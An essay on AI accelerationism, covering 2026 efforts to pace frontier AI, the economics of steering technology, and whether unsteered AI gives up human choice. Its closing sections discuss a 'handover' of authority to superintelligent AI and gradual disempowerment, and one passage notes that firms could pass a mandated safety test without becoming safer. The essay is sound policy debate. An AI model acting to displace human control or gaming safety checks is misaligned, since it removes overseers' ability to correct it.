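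Most of these cases fit the claim that people restrain technologies they can easily do without. The ozone treaty and the limited spread of nuclear weapons show that governments can also restrain something valuable if they can identify the producers and heavily penalize those who defy them. AI is more profitable than any of these technologies were when governments restrained them, so restraints on AI would have to be unusually strong to last.

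### Why push something that nothing can stop?

If nothing can stop the process, it seems odd to urge people to speed it up. Drago points out that Marx considered revolution a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to encourage one, and that Calvin preached to people whose fate he believed God had already decided. The Mechanize essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. Drago argues that the company needs talented people to believe the process is inevitable because it can't reach its goal without them.

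In the preface to *Capital* (1867), Marx wrote that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". An accelerationist can similarly hold that people can affect how soon an inevitable technology arrives. If AI will cure diseases, getting it earlier will save lives, which is a reason to work for it even if it is inevitable. Barnett and colleagues take this position, arguing that full automation is desirable as well as inevitable.

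But if people can bring the date forward, they may also be able to delay it. Suppose five laboratories are on course to build the same powerful AI in 24, 26, 28, 30 and 32 months. If the leader finishes six months early, the AI arrives in 18 months. If the leader finishes six months late, the second laboratory still builds it in 26 months, so the delay is only two months. To delay the AI until month 30, the first three laboratories would all have to slow down.

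This gives accelerationists good reason to think that one company can do more by speeding up than by slowing down. Slowing down can still work, because a law that held back all five laboratories by six months would delay the AI by six months.

Another answer is that belief in progress helps to bring it about. Land and his associates at Warwick used the word "hyperstition" for an idea that becomes real because people act on it. Moore's law held partly because chip companies planned their research around the predicted doubling. Likewise, investors who think powerful AI is inevitable will fund it, and legislators who think so may not bother to regulate it. This explains why e/acc's supporters would spread the belief, but it also weakens their claim that progress is unstoppable, since a process that depends on people's confidence could slow down if they lost it.

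### The attempt to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow down, or "deliberately pace", automated AI development. Stan (2026) reported the initial response in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the number of signatures later rose to 1,386. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan.

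The employees describe a multipolar trap, in which each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and say the world lacks the tools to slow down together. Heilbroner made much the same diagnosis in 1967, blaming technology's apparent autonomy on the weakness of the institutions for controlling it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented in *Pacing the Frontier* that the plan would work only if countries carried it out internationally.

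Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by the same evening, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on what developers and governments choose to do, rather than being fixed. But he considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

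One of Amodei's proposals is that a company wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to develop future ones. Anthropic has begun with an experimental 14-day wait. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei also says that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it, and was not responding to an incident.

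The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland explains that the effect is small because Anthropic continued its research during those weeks, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. A 14-day waiting period, if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over research, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

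*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods for new frontier models would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new frontier model, but it is limited because researchers keep using the best model already available. All these figures come from one model of a process nobody has yet observed, so they are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

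Anthropic is only one company, and it delayed only one part of its work, so the two or three days don't prove that slowing down is futile, though determinists could take them that way. The delay also gave Anthropic's staff six more weeks to secure the next model, even if dangerous AI will arrive at almost the same time. Olle Häggström thinks the measures are far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares them to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

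Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei says that lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If both are right, American laws alone could allow a delay of months, but a delay of several years would require China's cooperation.

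The US government has shown that it can restrain a leading AI company. Parekh reports that it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026, then restricted OpenAI's. However, taking a model off the market doesn't necessarily stop its developer from using it for research, which the proposed waiting period would restrict.

Congress has moved more slowly. Over the summer, 11 AI bills cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By early December there were three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. None is yet law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require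 developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the pace of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how many resources they put into developing them. The agency could also require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028.

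## Can public policy change the direction of AI?

Governments that don't want to slow AI down could still try to change its direction, so that companies build some kinds of AI sooner than others. Like e/acc's supporters, economists who study directed technological change start with the idea that profit pays for invention. But taxes, laws and government purchases affect what is profitable, so governments may be able to influence what people invent without choosing the inventions.

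### Where inventors look for profit

Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, set out the standard model. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, imagines firms that can invent machines for skilled workers or for unskilled ones. The price effect draws them towards machines that make expensive goods, which are usually the goods made by whichever workers are scarce. The market-size effect draws them towards machines that many workers could use. Acemoglu (2014), in *Directed Technological Change*, a set of lectures, combines the two effects in one formula:

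V_H/V_L = (p_H/p_L)^(1/β) · (H/L)

V_H is what a new machine for skilled workers is worth to its inventor, and V_L is what a new machine for unskilled workers is worth. The goods each group makes have prices p_H and p_L, H and L are the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, and β is the workers' share of revenue from those goods.

Suppose there are 50 million skilled workers and 100 million unskilled ones, β is one half, and skilled workers' goods cost 50% more. The ratio is 1.5² × 0.5, or 1.125, so a machine for skilled workers is worth 12.5% more than one for unskilled workers. If the number of skilled workers then doubles, they make more goods and the price of those goods falls. If buyers switch easily between the two kinds of goods, the price premium might shrink only to 26%, and the ratio would rise to 1.59. If buyers switch much less easily, skilled workers' goods might end up 5%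 cheaper than the others, and the ratio would fall to about 0.90.

Acemoglu uses the model to explain why American graduates' pay advantage grew even as graduates became more common. Having more graduates made it more profitable to invent tools for them. In the early 19th century, when unskilled workers were pouring into English cities, many inventors worked on machines that let such workers replace craftsmen.

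An AI company's largest market may be the wages that employers already pay. When Mechanize launched in 2025, its founders estimated that its potential market was all the wages in the world, about $60 trillion a year.

### How research gets stuck on a path

Inventors also build on earlier inventions. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) added this to a model with two kinds of technology, clean and dirty. In effect, it multiplied the earlier formula by a third ratio, A_c/A_d, the level of clean technology divided by the level of dirty technology. If the two are good substitutes and dirty technology starts far enough ahead, all research goes into dirty technology, which increases its lead. In the model, without any policy, the economy always ends in environmental disaster.

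Suppose dirty technology is twice as productive as clean technology, and research improves whichever one scientists work on by 2% a year. A subsidy that moved all the scientists to clean technology would let it catch up in 35 years. After that, clean research would be more profitable without help, and the government could end the subsidy. If the government waited ten years to begin, the gap would widen and catching up would take 45 years, so the switch would happen 20 years later than if it had started immediately.

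A temporary subsidy is enough only if clean and dirty energy are close substitutes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 3 if a 1% fall in the relative price of clean energy leads people to use 3% more of it relative to dirty energy. In the model, the elasticity has to be at least 1/(1−α), where α is the share of revenue that goes to machines, so the threshold is 1.5 if α is one third. Below the threshold, a growing economy keeps using more dirty energy even after all the research has moved to clean energy, so the policy has to be permanent. If people need the two kinds of energy together, only an end to growth prevents the disaster.

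Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a carbon tax to reduce pollution now and a research subsidy to change what people invent. A tax used for both purposes would be needlessly high. They accept that growth would be slower during the transition, because most production would still rely on a technology that nobody was improving.

### Evidence from energy, cars and vaccines

The oil shocks of the 1970s were an early test. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied American patents from 1970 to 1994 in 11 energy technologies and found that higher energy prices and better existing knowledge both led to more innovation. According to the summary of these results in Popp (2003), *Lessons From Patents*, a 10% rise in energy prices eventually raised patenting by about 3.5%, with more than half of the effect within five years. Solar energy patents rose from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975.

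Patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to inventors running out of good ideas to build on. National totals also can't be used to separate the effect of prices from that of other changes, such as the sharp rise in government spending on energy research after 1973.

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, compared 3,412 firms and individual inventors with car patents between 1986 and 2005. They calculated a fuel price for each by averaging prices across countries, weighted by where that firm or inventor had previously patented, so a rise in American fuel taxes counted for more if a firm had patented mostly in the United States. When a firm's fuel price was 10% higher, the firm produced about 10% more patents for electric, hybrid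 and hydrogen cars, and about 6% fewer for petrol and diesel engines.

Firms also tended to keep developing the kind of technology they had already patented. A firm with 10% more past engine patents produced 5.6% more new engine patents, but only 1.4% more clean ones. Aghion and colleagues simulated fuel prices staying at their 2005 level and found that clean technology would not catch up until well after 2030. A permanent 40% rise in fuel prices would have brought that date forward to 2020.

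Two findings by Aghion and colleagues fit the theory poorly. Government subsidies for clean research had no significant effect in the main estimates, although the 2012 model supports them. When the researchers used only data from 1991 onward, they found no significant effect of fuel prices on clean patents with two of their three statistical methods.

Amy Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) tested whether higher expected profits increase investment in vaccine research. It studied three American policies that made vaccines against six diseases more profitable. In 1986 the government protected makers of some childhood vaccines from most lawsuits, in 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, began to cover flu vaccination. The study compared these vaccines with others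 that the policies didn't affect. Clinical trials of new vaccines against the six diseases rose 2.5-fold, and each extra dollar of expected yearly revenue attracted about six cents of yearly investment.

She found no increase in patents or early-stage research, so the policies seem to have led companies to finish vaccines rather than do basic science. For most of the diseases, she judged the extra research wasteful because companies were mainly competing for one another's customers. In one case, new vaccines brought larger benefits than vaccinating more people with the old ones.

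More recent evidence from China supports the same conclusion. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, studied negotiations in which drug companies accepted lower prices in return for wider insurance coverage. The policy led to 0.56 more trials per disease each year, so the larger market seems to have outweighed the price cuts.

Changing the direction of innovation need not reduce it overall. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins studied household products such as air conditioners in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*. They found that energy prices changed the direction of innovation for some products but not others, and did not affect its overall rate. This offers some reassurance to those who share e/acc's fear that directing technology will cause stagnation, though the study covered only a few products.

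### AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them

Acemoglu and Simon Johnson apply these ideas to AI in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that companies put too much effort into replacing people and too little into giving them new tasks. They especially criticize "so-so" automation, in which a machine is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces. Supermarket self-checkouts are a common example. The cashiers lose their wages, while the shop saves only a little and customers do some of the work.

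Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, makes a similar case in his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*. He imagines an inventor in ancient Greece who automates all the work of the time, such as weaving tunics and making clay pots. The Greeks would have had plenty of pots and leisure, but no vaccines or aeroplanes, because most of today's wealth comes from things that people once couldn't do. The trap is political, because if machines replace people, workers lose their bargaining power, and with it much of their ability to demand a different kind of technology.

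There is good evidence that AI can help workers. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-service workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies. Workers using it resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained about twice as much. But in August 2025, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI tended to do the work rather than help with it.

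Even if AI replaces workers, a government could let companies build whatever is most profitable and then share the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, analyse when this is better than steering what companies build. Suppose one invention would gain owners $150 million and cost workers $50 million, while another would gain each group $40 million. If the government could move money without loss, it should choose the first and transfer $90 million from owners to workers. Workers would then gain $40 million, the same as from the second invention, and owners would gain $60 million instead of $40 million. But if half of every transferred dollar were lost to administration and avoidance, owners would have to pay $180 million for workers to receive $90 million, which is more than owners gained. With that transfer, the first invention would leave the two groups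 with less in total than the second.

Steering technology is worth more in countries with inefficient safety nets. Korinek and Stiglitz find that its value rises as machines begin to make labour less valuable, but falls beyond a certain point, when redistribution becomes the better policy. If machines could do almost everything, designing them to raise wages would make little sense, and Korinek and Stiglitz would steer technology towards people's well-being instead.

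### What a government could change

The United States taxes labour more heavily than machines. In 2020 Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated the effective tax rate at more than 25% on labour and about 5% on equipment and software. A law passed in 2025 permanently lets businesses deduct the full cost of most new equipment at once. Suppose a job costs $20 an hour before tax if a person does it and $22 if a machine does. With taxes of 25% and 5%, the employer pays $25 for the person and $23.10 for the machine, and so chooses the machine even though it costs more before tax.

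Bringing the two rates closer together would remove this distortion without requiring officials to judge any invention. But a higher tax on equipment would also fall on equipment that makes workers more productive, such as a nurse's scanner. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" on large companies. This tax would try to single out automation, so it would need a definition of automation.

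Governments can also create markets through procurement. Medicare, which spends about a trillion dollars a year, could pay clinics to use AI that lets nurses diagnose conditions they now refer to doctors. Finkelstein's results suggest that companies would respond, at least by finishing products that were already possible. She also cites the economist Michael Kremer's argument that a larger expected market may do more than ordinary research subsidies to attract research on a particular vaccine.

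Research funding is more useful for ideas that are far from the market. In 2023 Acemoglu, Johnson and David Autor called for public funding of AI that complements workers, along with more equal taxes and a team of AI experts to advise government agencies. The 2021 draft by Korinek and Stiglitz gives intelligent assistants as an example of innovation worth encouraging. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House promised to put workers first but relied mainly on training them to use AI, which adapts workers to the technology more than it adapts the technology to them.

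Liability law can also change the direction of AI. If companies had to pay for harm done by an AI that acted alone, but paid less when a doctor had checked the AI's advice, AI assistants would become more profitable. Reducing liability can encourage development, as it did when vaccine companies ran more trials after a 1986 law reduced the number of lawsuits they faced.

How legislators write a rule also affects what people invent. Until 1990, US law made most new coal-fired power stations install equipment that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Popp found that inventors made this equipment cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur. Then the Clean Air Act amendments limited total emissions and let companies trade permits. Inventors then filed fewer patents, but the equipment began to remove more sulphur. An AI law that required one particular safety test could similarly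 lead companies to find cheaper ways to pass the test without making their systems safer.

### AI has always had steering

Governments have influenced AI research since the 1950s, though e/acc's supporters sometimes write as if government interference would be new. The US Navy paid for the perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s, and the Pentagon's research agency funded the leading university AI laboratories from the 1960s. In Britain, a critical report in 1973 led the government to cut its support for AI, and research there shrank. Canada began funding a small group of neural-network researchers led by Geoffrey Hinton in 2004, when few others were interested. Their methods later became the basis of modern AI.

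Governments now influence AI hardware as well. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the limits several times. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion and a tax credit for building and expanding chip factories in America, and in 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel. The export limits may have changed the direction of research. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, designed its training methods around the weaker chips it could buy, much as the price effect predicts when something becomes scarce.

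Governments did most of this steering for military strength or national advantage, and much of it made AI develop faster, so many accelerationists would approve of it. Because of this steering, the current direction of AI is not simply the result of a free market, though that doesn't show that governments steer well.

### One model for both jobs

The comparison with energy is weakest for the most general AI models. In the 2012 model, improving coal plants doesn't improve solar panels, but the same improvement to a language model can help an accountant or replace her. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that users of its chat application handed over whole tasks about half the time, while businesses that built its models into their own software did so 77% of the time. A subsidy for training "helpful" models could therefore also pay for automation.

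So it makes more sense to steer products and their uses than the underlying models. Even then, a product that helps some workers may replace others. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb give the example of London's black-cab drivers, who spend years memorizing the streets. Navigation software automated that skill, which hurt the cab drivers but let many other people drive for a living.

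Officials can't easily predict such effects, which is a version of the knowledge problem. Cash machines seemed a clear case of automation, but they did not greatly reduce the total number of tellers. The economist James Bessen found that the average American city bank branch went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004, but because branches became cheaper to run, banks opened over 40% more of them. A tax on cash machines to protect tellers' jobs might have saved very few.

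A fuel tax is practical because petrol is easy to measure, but nobody can directly measure whether software helps workers. If the government paid for AI that helped workers, every company would say its product did. This is a good reason for governments to tax labour and machines equally and to base purchases on results, such as how many patients a clinic treats successfully, rather than draw up a list of approved technologies. It is a weaker reason to keep the present tax rates, which favour machines even though nobody predicted their effects.

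Rival countries may not follow, but changing AI's direction requires less agreement from them than slowing it does. The working-paper version of *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* includes a second region, and finds that policy in the richer one alone may prevent environmental disaster if clean and dirty technologies are close enough substitutes. Solar power is a partial example. Germany paid generous prices for solar electricity from 2000, the larger market attracted manufacturers, and the price of panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s. People all over the world then bought them because they were cheap. But most of the manufacturers that survived were Chinese, and many German ones went bankrupt. A country that paid to develop better AI assistants might likewise end up importing them.

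## Does leaving the machine unsteered give up human choice?

Governments may be able to influence AI's pace and direction, but that doesn't show that they should. E/acc's supporters think people do better to leave the process alone. Critics reply that people who leave it alone give up the right to decide what technology is for. Their charge takes three forms: that e/acc's founders mistake what tends to happen for what ought to happen, that its supporters trust a process instead of judging its results, and that nobody is held accountable for the harm.

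### The will of the universe

The philosopher David Hume remarked in 1740 that writers on morality often move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. The fact that smoking causes cancer gives someone a reason to stop only if she wants to avoid cancer, or ought to. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord move in this way from a claim about thermodynamics to the aim of following the "will of the universe".

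Some Victorian readers of Darwin argued the same way. Thomas Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, objected in an 1893 lecture that thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do. He thought moral progress depended on resisting the struggle for existence.

A defender of e/acc can supply the missing premise that greater and smarter civilizations are good. The argument then works, but the new premise needs its own defence, which physics can't provide. Suppose one civilization uses 100 units of energy and its members live well. Another uses 1,000 units, but its machines use 950 of them to fight one another. Anyone who prefers the first is judging civilizations by something other than the energy they capture.

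Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) accepts that people should align with the will of the universe. It also endorses Verdon's description of e/acc as a framework that anyone can fork, or copy and change, as programmers do with software. One fork is d/acc, from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who wants people to speed up mainly defensive technologies. People have to use their own values to choose between e/acc and d/acc, because the will of the universe gives no reason to prefer either.

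### Results and responsibility

Molly White argues in Citation Needed that e/acc, like effective altruism, can justify almost anything its followers want to do. The *Notes* are open to this objection because Beff Jezos and bayeslord say that an adaptive system will outperform a controlled one on "sufficiently long timescales" without saying how long. If the process did great harm for 30 years, a believer could always answer that 30 years was too short.

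The former technology executive Mike Brock makes a related complaint in Techdirt. He says that people who call their critics "decels" treat doubt as a moral failing, and that belief in a fixed technological path makes people forget they have any say in it. His claim that e/acc is fascist is much less convincing, because fascists wanted an all-powerful state, while the founders of e/acc warn against mass surveillance and corruption at the top of any hierarchy.

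Andreessen's faith is easier to test, because he points to results such as higher wages and longer lives. But he assigns responsibility unevenly. He writes that slowing AI will cause deaths, and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". By the same standard, people who rush AI would be responsible for deaths that more care could have prevented.

Suppose a diagnostic AI would save 100 lives a month, and three months of extra testing would find a flaw that would otherwise kill 500 people. Waiting would let 300 people die but save 500. If the flaw would kill only 100 people, the company should release the AI now. Andreessen's argument includes the deaths caused by delay but not the deaths that testing would prevent.

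### Delegating and abdicating

People can delegate a decision without giving up control of it. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, because ministers had been tempted to cut them before elections. Ministers still set the inflation target and can see whether the Bank meets it, and Parliament can take the power back. If any of these three conditions were missing, Parliament would have abdicated the decision rather than delegated it.

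A legislature can delegate to a market in the same way. If it decides not to regulate AI chips because it thinks chip makers know more than officials, it has made a choice, and it can make a different one next year. So someone can oppose nearly every current proposal to regulate AI without wanting people to give up their power to choose.

Andreessen's account includes much of what delegation requires. His standard is human welfare, and he insists that people remain in charge. "We are the apex predator; the lightning works for us," he writes, in a passage that Jones (2023) quoted in Fortune. But his account gives people little power to withdraw. Customers can refuse to buy a product and investors can sell their shares, but citizens who want to refuse a technology together need institutions that can examine and reject it. Andreessen counts many of the people who do that work among his enemies.

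*The no-human future* gives another reason to doubt that people would stay in charge. Vincent Lê writes that Land wanted to cure people of the belief that reality revolves around them. Around 1988 Land expected a revolution against capitalism to do this, but by 1993 he thought that capitalism's own technology would do it better. On that reading, Land was attracted to the process because humans would lose control, and Andreessen doesn't explain why his version would turn out differently.

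The *Notes* come much closer to giving up human choice. Beff Jezos and bayeslord measure success by the growth of a civilization that need not include people. They also think that any model simple enough for people to understand will fail, so people would be poor judges of whether the process was going well. Their proposed network states would let someone who disliked one government move to another. That is a real power, but nobody could leave the process as a whole, and if it ended in a civilization of machines, people could not reverse it.

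### The case that markets are choice

E/acc's supporters can answer critics that steering the machine is what reduces human choice, because a market consists of millions of people choosing. If a town of 1,000 people votes on which phone everyone will use, 501 of them can impose their choice on the other 499. If they buy their own phones, all 1,000 can have the one they want. A ban on a technology takes it away from everyone who would have chosen it.

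Buyers also have more reason than voters to choose carefully. A woman who studies two cars before buying gets the better one, but if she spends the same time studying two candidates, her vote will almost certainly not change the result. The legal scholar Somin (2026), in *Liberalism’s Uneasy Relationship with Democracy*, lists widespread voter ignorance and the tyranny of the majority among the ways democracy can threaten freedom.

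"Collective" steering usually means that a few people decide for the rest. When the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market in June 2026, officials decided for every customer at once. Central control of AI would give such officials a powerful tool to abuse. A market with many competing AI companies at least lets people switch from one to another.

This is a strong argument against letting officials choose people's phones, and a good reason to fear putting a single agency in charge of AI. It is weaker when there are only a few AI companies, because their heads also make decisions for everybody else. Somin distrusts majorities but does not reject democracy, which he says generally brings more liberty and happiness than other systems. Zwolinski (2026) goes further in *Democracy Belongs on the List*, arguing that classical liberals should count democracy among their core commitments,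 along with private property and free markets.

### What buyers can't choose

Buyers influence what a market produces by spending money, and some have much more of it than others. By the late 1990s, the maker of eflornithine, a drug that cures sleeping sickness, had stopped producing it because most of the patients were poor Africans. In 2000 other companies began selling the same drug in a cream that reduces women's facial hair. Both decisions accurately reflected what people could pay. Doctors and health officials protested, and in 2001 the drug company Aventis agreed to make the medicine again and donate it.

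Ludwig von Mises, who began the debate over socialist calculation, compared each penny a customer spends to a ballot. He admitted that rich people have more ballots, but said they got them by pleasing customers earlier. This is a fair defence of an inventor's fortune but a poor one of an inheritance, and it doesn't help a child with sleeping sickness, who never had a chance to earn any ballots.

A sale can affect people other than the buyer. In a passage that Gizmodo reprinted, Andreessen writes that falling prices help everyone who buys goods and services, "which is to say everyone". But the same people are also pedestrians, neighbours and workers, and a sale can harm them in those roles. Andreessen has compared resistance to AI with the "red flag" laws that once required a man to walk ahead of motor vehicles, and the economist John Quiggin uses the history of British roads to make this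 point against him.

John Q (2026) explains in *The red flag (not that one)* that Parliament passed the red flag laws because of steam traction engines, which frightened horses. It had dropped the flag requirement by 1878, before Karl Benz built the first petrol car. A better parallel is what happened after Britain abolished its speed limit in 1931. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, most of whom had not bought one. About 70% of the dead were pedestrians and cyclists, and barely one household in ten owned a car.

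In 1935 the British government set a limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas and enforced it. Road deaths fell by more than 10% in the first year. The fall can't all be credited to the limit, since compulsory driving tests and marked pedestrian crossings were introduced at about the same time, but those were public decisions too. Britain has kept its cars, yet road deaths are now below 2,000 a year, and deaths per kilometre travelled have fallen by around 99%.

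A safe street is also something nobody can buy alone. A driver who slows down by himself makes the street only slightly safer and arrives later than everyone else. Many drivers might therefore vote for a speed limit even though none of them would slow down without one. Some choices about AI are similar. A mother can refuse to buy her son an AI companion, but she can't keep his classmates from having one. The parents or the school would have to decide that together.

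Such cases justify a collective decision only when the harm to others is large enough, and voters can misjudge whether it is. But these cases show that leaving a decision to buyers sometimes removes the option most people want.

### Markets that governments made

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the Hungarian economic historian Karl Polanyi argued that British governments had built free markets deliberately. He doubted that such markets were ever a natural state that governments then disturbed. Parliament passed thousands of acts that turned common land into private property. In 1834 it tried to end payments to able-bodied poor people outside the workhouse, which left many with little choice but to take whatever wage they could get. "Laissez-faire was planned," Polanyi wrote, and enforcing it took a great deal of administration.

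He thought the resistance, by contrast, was largely unplanned. People of very different politics called for factory laws, public health measures and tariffs when markets threatened their livelihoods or surroundings. He called the spread of markets and the resistance to it a "double movement".

Polanyi probably exaggerated how new these markets were, since English people had been buying land and working for wages for centuries. E/acc's supporters can also accept Henry Farrell's point that free markets need a strong state and still want that state's laws to be few and stable.

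Still, if Polanyi is even roughly right, "leave it alone" is an incomplete instruction, because existing laws give some people an advantage even when a legislature doesn't change them. Copyright law affects whether an AI company must pay the writers whose books it uses. Liability law determines who pays when an AI agent takes money from the wrong bank account, and company law limits how much investors can lose.

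E/acc's allies have also been active in politics. Lê recounts how technology figures aligned with the movement supported Donald Trump in the 2024 election with donations and memes. After returning to office, Trump announced Stargate, a project to invest up to $500 billion in AI. These figures were entitled to campaign for the policies they wanted, but by doing so they were helping to steer the machine.

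### The handover dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began to argue in public about a more literal way to give up human choice, a "handover" in which people would let a superintelligent AI direct society, as Scott Alexander's Gardener would. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry had formed a "silent consensus" that this would happen. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree on it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball rejects the idea, and pointed out that people who held it five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has.

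The writer Ruxandra Teslo found the same resignation in San Francisco. An employee of a large AI laboratory told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and it was better than everyone dying. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) replies that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

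In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on November 25, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. He has also said that there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they decide less well. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Anthropic told Mills that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

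Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that society should not trade away self-determination for efficiency, just as it should not accept an autocrat who makes decisions faster (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

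Axios stood by its story. Amodei's post did not address the earlier remarks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements and the Axios framing uncharitable. All these companies compete for customers and political favour, so each has a reason to present itself as the defender of human control.

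Amodei's distinction is sound and close to the one between abdicating and delegating, but many small delegations can add up to an abdication. An AI that drafts one ministry's budget is completing a task. If AI drafted every ministry's budget and ministers could no longer follow the reasoning, it would be governing in practice, although nobody had voted for that. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a future in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science.

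Kulveit and colleagues warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition could push people to give up choice. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who observes that organizations do better the more they give themselves over to AI, whatever their original goals. The only better alternative to a handover that Mowshowitz knows of is not building superintelligence. E/acc's founders would hate to see a single AI in charge, but competition could leave people with as little say as they would have under one.

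### Decisions that people should keep

On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists at the Vatican that the future of AI is not predetermined. According to the Vatican's text, he said people therefore have a duty to guide its uses, to change them and, when necessary, to refuse them (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*).

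The pope also opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* quotes his warning that this could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". He was concerned with machines, but a market can leave people in a similar position. A worker who loses her job to an AI may hear from her employer that competition forced the decision, from the developer that it only sold a tool, and from her representative that nobody can stop progress. Each may be partly right, but she still has nobody to hold responsible.

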